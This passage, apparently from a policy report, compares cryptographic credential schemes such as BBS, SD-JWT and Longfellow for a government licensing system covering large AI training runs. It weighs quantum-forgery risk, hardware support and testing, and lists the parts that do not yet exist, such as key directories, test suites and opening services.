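Neuhaus also complains that most users, including himself, cannot decide in detail which facts to reveal and do not want to. Larkfield wouldn't face this problem, because the law would specify what a developer has to prove and the company's lawyers and engineers would handle the rest.

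Another obstacle was that phone makers did not build the necessary functions into their chips. ISRG's *Zero Knowledge Proofs from Credentials* adds that NIST, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security have not approved the algorithms best suited to zero-knowledge proofs. Even if they had, replacing every existing driving licence and passport would take years. An AI licensing scheme avoids the replacement problem, but a government agency would find it just as hard to justify an algorithm that its own security authority had not approved.

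### Few licensees and powerful adversaries

Forgery and rule changes matter more for a licensing body than for an identity wallet. The table compares the methods on the points that most affect both.

| Method | If a quantum computer exists | Support in signing hardware | Adding a new condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no query or job certificate | Safe if the agency signs with ML-DSA | Ordinary modules | The agency changes its own program |
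| SD-JWT and mdoc | Safe if the agency signs with ML-DSA | Ordinary modules | A new field or flag in every licence |
| BBS | Old proofs stay private, but forgery is possible | Little; the link to ECDSA hardware is still a draft | Attach another proof module |
| Attribute-based signatures | Old signatures stay private, but forgery is possible | None known | Write a new policy, if the labels exist |
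| Longfellow | Proofs are safe, but licences need ML-DSA signatures | Ordinary modules | Write and review a new circuit |
| Crescent and Vega | Forgery is possible | Ordinary modules | A new circuit; Crescent also needs a new setup ceremony |

People working on identity standards disagree about how much weight to give the quantum column. W3C's *Data Integrity 2025-06-27* (2025), a meeting summary, treats lasting unlinkability as crucial and protection from forgery as less important, since quantum computers could forge ECDSA signatures too. Frigo and colleagues report that the EU, Apple and Google would rather avoid new systems based on elliptic curves. Privacy deserves priority for identity cards because nobody can take back a leaked identity, but forgery matters more for AI licences because a forged one might allow a dangerous training run that nobody can undo.

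With forty licensees, unfinished drafts matter less than they would for a wallet. The agency can choose one version of the BBS draft, publish its exact text and test vectors, and have every licensee and operator install it in the same week. But no large market would maintain that version. According to W3C's January minutes, its work on post-quantum formats had stalled because nobody was available to edit them, even though those formats would serve the whole web. The agency would have to employ people to maintain its software and follow new research.

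Having few users also makes thorough testing possible. For the first year, each developer could send the proof to the operator and the full licence to an inspector, who would check that both led to the same conclusion. This would expose honest mistakes, but not a flaw that someone was saving to exploit later.

A government that wanted to train a forbidden model could assign dozens of specialists to find such a flaw, so 4.6 weeks of review is very little. A full year of one reviewer's time would probably cost no more than two days' rent for Larkfield's chips. Better still, the agency could write its circuit in a form that allows a machine-checked proof that the circuit accepts only licences meeting the written conditions. A format with a fixed position for every field would make this much easier. The proof would not catch a mistake in the conditions themselves, such as a wrong speed for a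 new chip.

Governments might also reject one another's algorithms. W3C's January minutes mention a request from China for a format using SM2, its national signature standard. The group expected this to be fairly simple because SM2 uses elliptic curves much as ECDSA does, but it had nobody to do the work unless experts from Chinese standards bodies joined.

With ordinary signatures, an operator can install one checking program for each country's algorithm. Longfellow would need a separate circuit for SM2, which uses a different curve and normally a different hash function. BBS would be harder to agree on, because countries would have to either all accept the same unfamiliar signature or accept that operators check several kinds of proof.

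Where several governments must approve each licence, each agency can sign the same licence with its own key, and the developer can use Longfellow to prove that it has all the signatures. Proving three ECDSA signatures takes 38 milliseconds on a laptop chip. This approach avoids joint signing, which is awkward with BBS, and no agency has to trust another's signing hardware. Ordinary security modules often support only ECDSA, so an agency that used BBS might also have to keep its signing key in software, even though that key is worth far more to a thief than any licensee's.

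### What nobody has built

Much of the cryptography exists at least as a draft. Most of what would connect it to AI training does not.

| Part | Nearest existing model | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Licence fields | W3C's data model, mobile driving licences | Agreed definitions of the cap, the types of training and the sites |
| Job request | Cloud rental contracts | A common format, and an official speed for each chip |
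| Proof of coverage | Age checks | A circuit or set of BBS modules for the licence's terms |
| Directory of agencies' keys | The EU's lists of trusted providers | An international body to run it |
| Test suite | The EU wallet's conformance tests | False licences and false proofs that every operator must reject |
| List against double use | Drafts for web credits | A keeper that all operators trust, and rules for outages |
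| Opening service | Standard threshold encryption | Software, a shared log and a treaty |

The licence fields and the job request need no new cryptography, but everything else depends on them. Engineers and lawyers would have to agree on how to define them before anyone could write the circuit.

The directory is the easiest part to copy. Biometric Update describes national lists of approved trust services in the EU, along with machine-readable lists of wallet providers and of the authorities that may issue attributes. An operator could use a similar list to look up which agencies may license training and their public keys. Deciding who may add a key is harder, because a government that could add one secretly could issue licences in another agency's name.

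The test suite has to contain more proofs that should fail than proofs that should pass. For each condition, it should include a proof that breaks only that condition, such as a cap one unit too low, a licence that expires a day before the job ends, or a row's hash placed after the end of the signed text. The last case matters because, as ISRG's discovery shows, software that accepts every genuine licence can still accept a forged one.

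The shared list and the opening service are the least advanced, because they depend on agreements between governments as well as on software. Someone would have to run both around the clock, keep their records for years, and answer to states that may be accusing one another of cheating. Identity wallet projects are not a model for this, because a wallet normally does not have to count how often its holder has proved something, or identify that person at the request of several rival governments.
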